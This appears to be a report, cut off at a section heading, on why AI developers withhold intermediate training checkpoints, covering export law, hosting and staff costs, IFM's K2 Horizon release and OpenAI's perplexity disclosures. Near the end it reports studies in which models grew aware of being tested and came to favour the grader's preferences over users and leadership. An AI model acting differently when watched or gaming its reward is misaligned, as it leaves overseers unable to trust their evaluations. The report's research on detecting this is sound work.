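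Most of the legal argument was about whether answering a foreign user's prompt counts as an export. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that such a user gets access to the model's capabilities while the weights stay in the United States. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had long treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. A customer sued to overturn the order.

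Publishing weights would have been a clearer case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says access to weights is "probably a technology release", which the rules cover. If Anthropic had published the final weights of Mythos 5 during those 18 days without a licence, it would probably have violated the order. It is less certain that publishing a checkpoint from halfway through training would have done so, since the order named only the two models. Export rules exempt software that is already widely available, but it is unclear whether a company under such an order could use that exemption by publishing the software itself.

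To gauge how much danger Anthropic's models added, some members of Congress asked in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, whether other public models that remained unrestricted, including open-weight ones, had the same ability. If they did, restricting Anthropic's models would have done little to keep that ability from foreign users.

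Because the order was withdrawn and the category for weights was removed, neither measure now prevents an American developer from publishing checkpoints. The government could still send another company a similar order with little warning. Anthropic complied by disabling its models, but a developer that had published the weights could not have done the same. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the general point that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

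Companies may therefore be more cautious about their strongest models after June 2026. But export controls can't be why OpenAI withheld GPT-2's checkpoints in 2019 or why DeepSeek turned down the request for DeepSeekMoE's, because both decisions came before the United States had any specific control on model weights.

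## The cost of storing, hosting and supporting checkpoints

Cost, unlike export controls, could have influenced OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2's checkpoints and DeepSeek's decision to turn down the request for DeepSeekMoE's. Every developer pays to store the checkpoints it keeps, and one that publishes them also pays for hosting, downloads and staff time. Anyone can estimate the hosting bill from storage companies' published prices, but staff time is harder to estimate and probably matters more.

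### The monthly bill for a large model

Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines, has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion at a time, because it sends each input to the parts of the model best suited to handle it (Brodsky, *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI*). A checkpoint has to include all 975 billion. Suppose Thinking Machines had kept 154 checkpoints, as EleutherAI did for each Pythia model. At two bytes per parameter, a common format for published weights, each checkpoint would take up 1.95 terabytes (TB) and the series about 300 TB.

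A checkpoint for resuming training is much larger. It might hold the two-byte weights, a more precise copy of them at four bytes per parameter, and Adam's two running averages at four bytes each. At 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint would take up about 13.7 TB and the series about 2,100 TB.

Hugging Face's *Storage limits* lists extra public storage at $12 per TB per month, or $10 for customers who buy 50 TB. Cloudflare's *Pricing* lists a rate equal to $15 per TB. Toor's *How is Amazon S3 Priced?* lists Amazon's standard storage at $23 per TB for the first 50 TB, $22 for the next 450 TB and $21 after that.

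| Series | Size | Hugging Face, per month | Cloudflare, per month | Amazon, per month | 100 full downloads from Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 154 checkpoints, weights only | 300 TB | $3,000 | $4,500 | $6,700 | $1.5 million |
| 154 checkpoints with optimizer state | 2,100 TB | $21,000 | $31,500 | $44,700 | $10.5 million |
| 20 checkpoints, weights only | 39 TB | $500 | $600 | $900 | $0.2 million |
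| 20 checkpoints with optimizer state | 273 TB | $2,700 | $4,100 | $6,100 | $1.4 million |

Hugging Face negotiates prices above 50 TB, so the larger figures in its column assume the $10 rate still applies. A company might pay nothing beyond its subscription, because Hugging Face's *Team & Enterprise plans* lists a plan with 500 TB of public storage, enough for the whole weights-only series. Free accounts get space on a best-effort basis, but Hugging Face asks people to upload large models only if others will find them useful, which it judges partly by downloads.

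Keeping checkpoints without publishing them is cheaper still. Toor puts the price of Amazon's slowest archive, which takes hours to retrieve a file, at about $1 per TB per month. A developer that had not decided whether to publish could keep all 2.1 petabytes there for two years for about $50,000, plus retrieval fees. The fast disks attached to a training cluster cost more, so a developer has good reason to clear them. A busy team might delete old checkpoints instead of moving them, but deleting them would be a false economy if the developer thought it might want them later.

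### Who pays for downloads

On Amazon, downloads could cost far more than storage. The table uses a price of $0.05 per gigabyte, which Toor and Cloudflare's *What is AWS data transfer pricing?* both give for traffic above 150 TB a month. Both sources have an interest in making Amazon look expensive, because Cloudflare and Toor's employer, Cloudian, sell rival products. The real price would probably be lower, because AWS invites customers who transfer more than 500 TB a month to negotiate, according to its *Amazon S3*. According to Cloudflare, NASA obtained special pricing for an Earth science archive that NASA expected to reach 247 petabytes by 2025, more than 100 times the size of the largest series in the table.

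The developer can also avoid this bill. Cloudflare charges for requests but not for the data it sends. Even if each request fetched only 100 megabytes, 100 full downloads of the weights-only series would cost about $110. Amazon's "requester pays" setting charges the person downloading instead. A researcher would then pay about $170 to download one checkpoint and about $19,000 for the whole series. Amazon does not charge for transfers to its own machines in the same region, so a researcher who rented computers there could avoid the download charge.

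A hundred full downloads is also a high estimate. Downloading one copy of the weights-only series at one gigabit per second would take four weeks and require 300 TB of disk space. Most people would probably download only a few checkpoints.

### Comparison with the cost of training

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, although the estimate relies partly on vague public statements by xAI. Storing the weights-only series on Amazon for a year, plus 100 full downloads, would cost $1.58 million, or 0.3% of the training cost. With optimizer state, the total would be $11 million, or 2.3%. A year on Cloudflare would cost $54,000 for the weights alone and $378,000 with optimizer state, both less than 0.1% of the training cost.

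Developers also spend much more on computing than the final training run costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends $1.58 million about every 20 minutes.

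Hosting would be a larger share of the cost for a model built like Inkling, because the size of a checkpoint depends on all the model's parameters, while the computation for each training token depends mainly on the 41 billion in use. If a developer trained such a model on 30 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the run would take about 7 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb. Denain and Wu's formula puts the cost at about $17 million, with GPUs running at a quarter of their peak speed and costing $2 an hour. The $1.58 million Amazon bill would be almost a tenth of that, and the $11 million bill about two-thirds. A small developer would notice either bill, though it could still choose Cloudflare.

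Denain and Wu report that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on research and development computing in a year. The $1.58 million bill would be about 1% of either figure. A developer worried about the bill could add just one weights-only checkpoint from just before annealing instead of publishing the whole series, which would cost $29 a month at Cloudflare. Hosting prices can't explain why a company of this size would publish no checkpoints at all.

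### Publishing 20 checkpoints instead of 154

Thinning the series to 20 checkpoints cuts storage and download costs by about 87%, and for many studies little information is lost. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained five small Pythia models nine more times each, with different random starting weights and differently composed batches, and released about 7,000 new checkpoints, 154 per run. To save computation, it tested only 27 from each run on standard benchmarks. It also cites a study of ten 7-billion-parameter models that used 21 checkpoints from each.

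If the 20 checkpoints are evenly spaced, they can miss changes early in training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that their models learned to match pronouns to gender between steps 100 and 1,000, and began giving better than random answers at around step 1,000. If EleutherAI had saved 20 evenly spaced checkpoints of Pythia, the first after the start would have been at step 7,150, after both changes. Van der Wal and colleagues' selection included steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then step 1,000, then every 10,000 steps from step 3,000. A developer with only 20 checkpoints to publish could follow the same pattern with wider gaps, and reserve a few for annealing.

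Researchers could use such a series to follow test scores, social biases and broad changes in a model's internal structure. They could also fine-tune checkpoints from different points in the run, as Springer and colleagues did, or measure how annealing affects the model. But 20 checkpoints would be much less useful for identifying which text caused a change. Spread evenly over Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, they would be 275 billion tokens apart. A spike in the training error could start and end between two checkpoints without being visible in either. Membership inference would also be harder.

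### Staff time, review and embarrassment

Before publishing a checkpoint, staff have to convert it from the company's internal format, check that it loads correctly and describe where in the training run it came from. An open-weight developer has already done much of this work for its final weights, and the same code will usually run earlier checkpoints of the same model. The company may also do similar conversions routinely for internal use, as ByteDance does. A closed developer would also have to publish code that runs the model.

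Scripts can do most of the uploading. Hugging Face recommends keeping each file under 200 gigabytes, so each weights-only Inkling checkpoint would need at least ten files and the full series would need about 1,540. That is well below its recommended maximum of 100,000 files per repository.

Even so, the labour could easily cost more than the storage. Suppose five people, each costing the company $500,000 a year, spend three months preparing the series. These numbers are invented, but the $625,000 total would pay for more than 11 years of weights-only storage at Cloudflare. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that research and development staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing the frontier models it examined.

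The other work those five people could have done may matter more than their pay. *The finances of AI* gives revenue per employee as roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. At those rates, the same 15 months of work correspond to about $17.5 million and $8 million in revenue. These figures overstate the loss, because a company does not lose its average revenue per employee when someone works on something else. But a manager who wants engineers for the next model may well refuse to assign them to an old one. Anthropic's teams reportedly weigh effort in the same way when deciding whether to publish papers.

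Legal and safety review adds to the work. If lawyers and safety staff together spent two working days on each checkpoint, 154 checkpoints would take 308 days and 20 would take 40. They probably would not need to review every checkpoint separately, because the legal questions mostly concern the data for the whole run, and safety staff could test a few late checkpoints thoroughly and check the earlier, weaker ones more quickly. Even if review took little time, the risk of a lawsuit might still keep a developer from publishing.

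Support is a smaller obstacle. A company could publish the files with a notice that it won't answer questions. The Ai2 and Hugging Face teams that added checkpoints on request evidently considered the work manageable, though they did not say in their replies how long it took.

The company might also have to explain mistakes that outsiders find. Van der Wal and colleagues found two unusual runs among their 50 training runs, both with spikes in the training error. They also found that their smaller models' accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as other researchers had already seen in small models. In a commercial model, a fall like that could worry customers even if the finished product worked well. Outsiders would find it harder to spot an abnormal run at a frontier developer, because they would not have nine other runs of the same model for comparison. Embarrassment is a real risk,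 but nobody can reliably estimate how much it would cost the company.

### What it costs researchers to use them

Checkpoints of a large model are expensive to study even if they are free to download. Inkling uses only 41 billion parameters at a time, but a computer normally has to hold all 975 billion in memory to run it at full speed. At two bytes each, the parameters would fill 25 H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A researcher would probably rent four machines with eight GPUs each. At $2 per GPU-hour, which is within the range Epoch AI used for Grok 4, the machines would cost $64 an hour. If testing a checkpoint took ten hours, another invented figure, testing 20 checkpoints would cost $12,800 and testing all 154 would cost almost $100,000.

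Fine-tuning the model would cost more. At 14 bytes per parameter, the weights and optimizer state alone would fill 171 of these GPUs. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model would need fewer GPUs, but they would not show how the whole model responds to further training.

Cost already limits research on much smaller models. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied how a model's internal features develop. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. They found that features for single words were present from the start, while features for broader concepts formed gradually.

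Xu and colleagues started each autoencoder after the first from the previous checkpoint's autoencoder, which cut training to less than a twentieth of the usual number of steps. Covering 154 checkpoints therefore took the equivalent of fewer than nine full training runs. The method relies on neighbouring checkpoints being similar, so it might save less computation if the checkpoints were further apart. Even with this saving, they studied only models of 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters because computing power and available checkpoints were limited.

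Cost also kept van der Wal and colleagues from retraining models with more than 410 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, their roughly 7,000 new checkpoints would take up about 1.9 TB in total, slightly less than one checkpoint of Inkling. A developer could reasonably expect few researchers to use a full series of checkpoints from a model as large as Inkling.

This does not explain why developers withhold checkpoints of their smaller models, which many more people could study. If DeepSeek had kept 154 checkpoints of its 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE, the weights would have taken up 4.9 TB. Hosting them would cost $74 a month at Cloudflare's current price, and a researcher could run each checkpoint on a single H100. DeepSeek may have had better uses for its engineers' time in 2024, but the price of storage is unlikely to be the reason it did not publish checkpoints.

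## Large training runs whose checkpoints were published

A few developers have published checkpoints of models much larger than DeepSeekMoE, and their experience can be used to test the reasons for withholding checkpoints. The table lists some of the best-documented series, with Pythia for comparison.

| Model | Developer, year | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Checkpoints published | Data order |
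|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (largest) | EleutherAI, 2023 | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2 × 10²² | 154 | Recoverable for every batch |
| K2-65B | LLM360, 2024 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | All that LLM360 saved | Exact training data published |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2, 2025 | 32 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | A series from each stage | Data and code published |
| K2 Horizon 0.9B | IFM, 2026 | 0.9 billion | 5.6 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 36 | In part |
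| K2 Horizon 3.7B | IFM, 2026 | 3.7 billion | 23.8 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ | 68 | In part |
| K2 Horizon 7B | IFM, 2026 | 7 billion | 23.8 trillion | 9.9 × 10²³ | 70 | In part |
| K2 Horizon 32B | IFM, 2026 | 32 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 69 | In part |
| K2 Horizon 36B-A4B | IFM, 2026 | 36 billion, about 4 billion in use | 23.8 trillion | 6.7 × 10²³ | 69 | In part |
| K2 Horizon 375B-A23B | IFM, 2026 | 375 billion, 23 billion in use | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 68 | In part |

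The operation counts assume six operations per parameter per token and exclude post-training. Inkling and two of the K2 Horizon models use only some of their parameters at a time, so their counts include only the parameters in use.

### Policy and exception

All the developers in the table are non-profit groups or research institutes that publish checkpoints as a matter of policy. In 2023, LLM360 criticized other developers for releasing only final weights. In 2024, it released every checkpoint it had saved from K2-65B, along with the code, logs and exact pretraining data. K2-V2 followed in 2025. Ai2 does the same for Olmo. The Swiss model Apertus 8B also has public checkpoints, which Rofin and colleagues used to study annealing.

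LLM360's *K2-V1*, its collection for the 65-billion-parameter model, has separate pages for K2-Spike-1 and K2-Spike-2, which, judging by their names, are checkpoints from two spikes in the training error. Few people seem to want them. The collection shows 8 and 5 downloads for the two spikes and 66 for the main model, compared with about 2,250 for the chat version and 5,210 for the training data. Hugging Face's counters normally cover only the past month, and a single download can lead to a paper that many people read, but a company that doubts anyone would use its checkpoints could still cite these figures.

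Companies have been less consistent. DeepSeek changed its practice, Meta published its logbook for OPT, and NVIDIA published part of its data. These partial releases suggest that companies decide separately for each item and each model, which fits reasons such as effort and legal caution better than it fits a general rule of secrecy.

### How the K2 Horizon checkpoints arrived

K2 Horizon is the best recent test because the release is large and its history is documented. IFM is part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), and K2 Horizon continues LLM360's series of K2 models. Xing told Reuters on 3 September 2026 that the release included intermediate checkpoints, but those for at least three of the six models had not yet been published.

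IFM wrote on the model card for its flagship, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, that it had released the final checkpoint and that the intermediate checkpoints, the data and the training code "will be released". It used the same words for the sparse 36-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*. For the dense 32-billion-parameter model, even the final checkpoint was still to come, according to *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*. IFM described the intermediate checkpoints as already released only for the 7-billion-parameter model, in *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*.

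Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, noticed the mismatch the day after the launch and tried the links to the training data. The server refused access, and neither dataset was among IFM's 17 public ones. Cornelißen concluded that IFM had announced more than it had yet delivered, but that this was not fraud.

IFM has since published the checkpoints promised on the flagship's card, at most about three months after the promise. *K2-Horizon* (2026), its technical report of November, lists 380 checkpoints across the six models, 68 of them for the flagship, each with a link to the files on Hugging Face. The reason for the delay is unclear. The institute was still finishing the 32-billion-parameter model in September, and its staff may have had more urgent work. If so, the delay was a mild case of the staff-time problem that companies also face.

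### What 68 checkpoints can show

IFM published 68 checkpoints of the flagship, fewer than one in 25 of those it saved. It saved the model about every 250 steps and deleted older checkpoints during training to save space, keeping milestones usually every 5,000 steps. Pretraining took 450,000 steps, enough for about 1,800 regular saves and 90 milestones. The 68 published checkpoints also cover later stages, so they can't include all of the pretraining milestones.

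IFM deleted most of its checkpoints during the run, even though it intended to be open. A company that doesn't intend to be open has less reason to keep even the milestone checkpoints, so it may have few to publish if it later changes its mind.

Even if all 68 checkpoints came from pretraining, the average gap between them would be about 6,600 steps, or 220 billion tokens. That is roughly a hundred times the gap between Pythia's regular checkpoints, and too wide for researchers to tell which text caused a change.

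IFM's release includes checkpoints from stages that outsiders rarely see. After pretraining, IFM trained the flagship on about 1.9 trillion tokens of selected data in four stages, which it calls mid-training, and lowered the learning rate during the first. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 70.7 after the first stage, 78.0 after the second, 78.1 after the third and 84.9 after the fourth. IFM then made five copies of the model and used reinforcement learning to specialize each one, for example in search or scientific reasoning. It merged their weights into one model and fine-tuned the result. With checkpoints from each stage, outsiders can investigate which step introduced a given behaviour, which they can't do for most commercial models.

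The pretraining checkpoints are also easy to build on. IFM pretrained the flagship in two phases, each with a short warm-up followed by a constant learning rate, and never lowered the rate before mid-training. Every pretraining checkpoint after a warm-up therefore predates annealing.

IFM itself did something similar between the two phases. It changed the data mixture, discarded the optimizer state, and restarted from the weights alone, raising the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. Training then continued for another 240,000 steps. This supports the view that keeping the optimizer state secret protects little once the weights are public.

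K2 Horizon's checkpoints may not show how commercial models develop, because a pattern in them might come from IFM's unusual training data. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that other models or programs wrote them, and many of these texts contain worked reasoning. IFM also added conversations and records of models using tools during mid-training. It warns that its intermediate checkpoints have an advantage in comparisons with other developers' base models and a disadvantage in comparisons with fully post-trained ones.

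### How much of the data order is recoverable

Four of the models trained on the same corpus of 22 trillion tokens, in two different orders. The 3.7-billion-parameter model and the sparse 36-billion-parameter model trained on identical batches at every step, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models shared the other order. This is useful even to someone who doesn't know what was in the batches. If the first two models differ at step 500,000, the difference must come from their size, design, settings or random starting weights, because both had trained on the same text.

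IFM lists data, code and training logs among its artifacts, but no record of which documents went into which batch. It shuffled its web text with fixed random seeds, so someone with the same input files and configuration could in principle reproduce that shuffle.

Getting the same input files is harder. IFM published 21.6 terabytes of data, most of which it produced or processed itself. It does not redistribute the public datasets it used (about 9.4 trillion tokens in the stock it prepared for mixing) or its multilingual text (about 1.9 trillion). An outsider could download many of these from their original publishers, but to rebuild the batches they would need the same versions, cleaned in the same way. One changed file could shift everything after it. Pythia remains the better choice for work that needs the exact order, although its models are old and small.

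IFM's data release left out datasets that other people had published under their own licences, but IFM still released the checkpoints of models trained on them. Concern about redistributing text evidently need not stop a developer from publishing weights. The example is weaker evidence on whether fear of copyright claims does, because a research institute in Abu Dhabi that documents its sources is in a different position from an American company that trained on pirated books.

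### Failures in public

K2 Horizon also shows what a company might find embarrassing about its own training runs. While pretraining the flagship, IFM skipped the latest checkpoint and went back to an earlier one 40 times. The worst stretch came near the end of the first phase, when the training error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 around step 199,555. IFM resumed from step 199,500, but the error kept spiking at nearly the same place. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared a little further on. IFM resumed from step 200,500 more than 40 times before a rollback to step 200,000 solved the problem.

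Outsiders could not have reconstructed any of this from the published weights. Half of the spikes in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer, and the checkpoints are thousands of steps apart. IFM also later discarded the stretches of training where 69% of that phase's spikes occurred, so those spikes are not part of the final model's history. IFM described the spikes in its report and published the training logs. A company that released a similar series of checkpoints without its logs would reveal very little about such spikes.

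During the first stage of mid-training, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell by about 28 percentage points, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 15. At the next checkpoint that IFM evaluated, both scores were higher than before the fall. For researchers, this temporary drop is one of the more interesting findings in the release, because neither the training error curve nor the final weights showed any sign of it. A sales department might view it less favorably, even though it did not harm the finished model.

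IFM also disclosed that it had found benchmark questions in its own training data. It removed 197,149 matches from 88,625 documents, and another 12,616 from two collections it finished later. The tool it used would not find paraphrased or translated questions. Any developer that trains on web data has this problem, and if it publishes neither data nor checkpoints, others will find it hard to check how well it handled the problem.

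### What the checkpoints leave out of the recipe

K2 Horizon provides a clear example of valuable knowledge that a series of checkpoints would not contain. It can't show whether checkpoints would reveal a secret training recipe, because IFM published the recipe.

IFM had to choose between three data mixtures: one heavy in web text, one heavy in mathematics and one heavy in instructions and answers. For each mixture, it trained 33 small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured how error fell as model size increased. It used these measurements to predict the average score on 13 benchmarks for a model with 31.2 billion parameters.

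| Mixture | Measured at 1.5 billion parameters | Predicted at 31.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy in web text | 36.6 | 57.4 |
| Heavy in instructions | 40.5 | 55.1 |

The mixture that did best in the small runs was predicted to do worst at full size. IFM therefore used a mixture based on the web-heavy one. It has not trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the alternative, so the prediction is unconfirmed.

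A rival with only the checkpoints might have guessed that the model was trained on a lot of web text. The rival would not have learned that the obvious small-scale test favors the opposite choice, which is the finding most likely to save it from an expensive mistake.

The flagship's final weights take up 758 gigabytes. If every checkpoint of a model is as large as its final weights, the flagship's 68 checkpoints take up about 52 terabytes and all 380 checkpoints about 64. Hosting all 380 would cost about $640 a month at Hugging Face's listed price for large customers, which is $10 per terabyte per month. Hosting the training data would add another $216 a month.

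### The distance to the frontier

MBZUAI calls K2 Horizon the largest fully open model release in AI history, but even this model used far less training compute than the strongest commercial models.

The flagship read 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and 1.9 trillion in mid-training, and each token passed through 23.6 billion parameters. That gives

6 × 23.6 billion × 17.0 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

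vLLM's *K2-Horizon-375B*, a guide to running the model, puts the parameters in use at 26.7 billion. The difference is the size of the two tables that turn tokens into numbers and back again, which IFM leaves out of its count. Including them raises the total to 2.7 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning on 330 billion more tokens adds about 2%, and the stretches that IFM discarded and the reinforcement learning would add something more.

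Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, roughly 210 times the flagship's total by the lower count and 185 times by the higher one. The dense 32-billion-parameter model in the same release as the flagship took 4.6 × 10²⁴, almost twice the flagship's total, because it used all its parameters on every token and was trained on more text. Grok 4 took about 110 times as many operations as that model. Fully open dense models go up to about 70 billion parameters, and training one on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-eightieth of Grok 4's total. The largest runs with public checkpoints are therefore within about two orders of magnitude of Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Newer models may well have used more.

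Compute is a crude measure of how similar two models are. K2 Horizon's sparse 36-billion-parameter model took about a seventh of the compute needed to train its dense 32-billion-parameter model on the same data. After mid-training, the sparse model scored 86.9 on MMLU, against 88.1 for the dense one, and 92.8 on a test of simple programming, against 91.2. If a design change can save that much compute, a hundredfold gap in compute could correspond to a much smaller gap in ability, or to a larger one if the commercial developer has better designs that it keeps secret.

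The count also leaves out work that other developers did. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions in about 800 billion tokens of IFM's mathematics data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this required around 5 × 10²² operations, or 2% of the flagship's training. But the solutions are good because Alibaba had already trained Qwen3, and IFM's total includes none of that training. It also excludes the training of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which wrote much of the rest, and of Kimi K3, which supplied examples for the final fine-tuning.

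The flagship is closer to commercial models in benchmark scores than in compute, though the gap varies by benchmark. IFM compared it with GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, two closed OpenAI models.

| Test | K2 Horizon 375B-A23B | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools (Toolathlon-Verified) | 65.3 | 64.8 | 67.5 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, no tools) | 32.0 | 38.5 | 39.5 |
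| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 8.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |

Cornelißen pointed out that nobody independent had repeated IFM's measurements when K2 Horizon was released. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra the same day, so the two OpenAI models compared with K2 Horizon were no longer the company's best. If the scores hold up, researchers can study how a model learns to use tools through public checkpoints of one that uses them about as well as a recent commercial product. In research-level physics, the last public checkpoint is still well behind even the two older OpenAI models.

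## Reported results and evaluator access in place of publication

A developer that keeps its checkpoints private can still publish measurements of them or let chosen outsiders evaluate them. OpenAI did both in November 2026. Other researchers still get no files to study, so what they can learn depends on what the developer decided to measure and which outsiders it chose.

### Loss at the end of a run

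OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the training method, but it did include a graph of loss, or prediction error, on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Each point gave one model's final loss and the compute OpenAI had used to train it. OpenAI fitted the smaller models with the curve

*L* = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

where *L* is the loss, *C* is compute, *a* and *b* set how fast the loss falls (*b* is negative), and *c* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The smaller models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. OpenAI said it made the prediction shortly after the run began.

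Each point on this graph comes from the end of a separate training run, so the graph doesn't show how GPT-4 changed during training. OpenAI also scaled the compute axis so that GPT-4's total equalled 1, which hid the number of operations. Because the company published the prediction together with the result, readers have to trust its claim that the prediction came first.

### Perplexity by date

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a longer record of the same kind. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's internal measurements of log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a test text, take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The log-perplexity is the average of these logarithms with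 the sign reversed:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower score is better. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities OpenAI associates with different scores. The middle column below converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct token.

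| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | More than about 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | New abilities that OpenAI expects but cannot name |

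The graph has one point for each base model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and a further internal model, placed by date of release or evaluation, so "perplexity over time" refers to calendar time. OpenAI did not show how any one model's loss fell during training, although it almost certainly has those curves. Storage costs can't be the reason, because a curve would fill only a few kilobytes. The curves may not have mattered to Pachocki's argument, which was about progress from one model to the next.

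Readers have drawn different conclusions from the graph. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that scores then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. He infers that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Raschka takes the graph as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued.

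Both could be right, because the graph does not show how much compute each model took. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.2's base model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute (an invented figure) and got the same loss, its pretraining had improved a great deal. If it used ten times GPT-4's compute, something had gone badly wrong. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which currently shows dates. OpenAI's 2023 graph showed relative compute without dates, but readers can't easily combine the two graphs because the older one measured loss in bits per word.

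The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, might also explain part of the flat stretch. Suppose a model's errors on a file add up to 910 over 1,000 tokens, for a log-perplexity of 0.91. If a new tokenizer cut the same file into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model would score 1.01. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If it doesn't, and the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens from code, the models after GPT-4 were better than they look. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the tokenizer's effect.

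Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of text. Since OpenAI scored every model on the same snapshot, an unlucky choice of files would tend to shift all the scores together. That would more easily explain scores that are all too high or too low than a sudden bend in the curve. But the age of the code could cause a bend. If the snapshot uses recent programming libraries, newer models may predict it better partly because their training data covers those libraries.

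Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of the measure. It misses improvements from post-training, and code is a poor test of the general ability of old models such as GPT-2. No one knows the lowest possible score, the *c* in the formula above, either. A model that improved from 0.76 to 0.68 on this code would have removed half of its avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30.

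Outsiders can't repeat any of these measurements because they have neither the base models nor the test text, so they have to trust the results OpenAI reports. OpenAI has some reason to keep the text private, since a published test can end up in later models' training data and inflate their scores.

The post also helps explain OpenAI's secrecy. Pachocki writes that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighs this. He wants developers to agree on a perplexity that none of them will go below until they can monitor their models better. OpenAI therefore still believed in 2026 that even a single number describing each base model had competitive value. Pachocki is concerned about revealing how far ahead or behind OpenAI is, which a series of checkpoints would also reveal.

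### Results from post-training checkpoints

Developers and their partners have also reported changes between checkpoints in post-training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study with Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda). During one experimental reinforcement learning run, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

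This matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell from the two rates what in the training caused the rise, since the run's tasks and rewards are private. The model may also have become more likely to write down a suspicion that it was being tested, which it would previously have left unstated. With a series of checkpoints, outsiders could look for signs of the suspicion in the model's internal activity before it appeared in writing.

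According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), further joint work showed that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favor the preferences of the grader that scores their answers in training. They favored these preferences even over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. Outsiders can't test whether this also happens in an ordinary commercial run, or when it begins.

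The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The first completed a cybersecurity exercise in three of ten attempts and the second in six of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. If the two checkpoints had been equally good, and nine of the 20 attempts had succeeded overall, the second would have done at least this much better about 18% of the time. Calculating a rate of improvement would also require knowing how much training separated the checkpoints, which the two counts don't show. The results are still more independent than OpenAI's perplexity scores because they came from an outside body.

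### Altman's promise and the plans that followed

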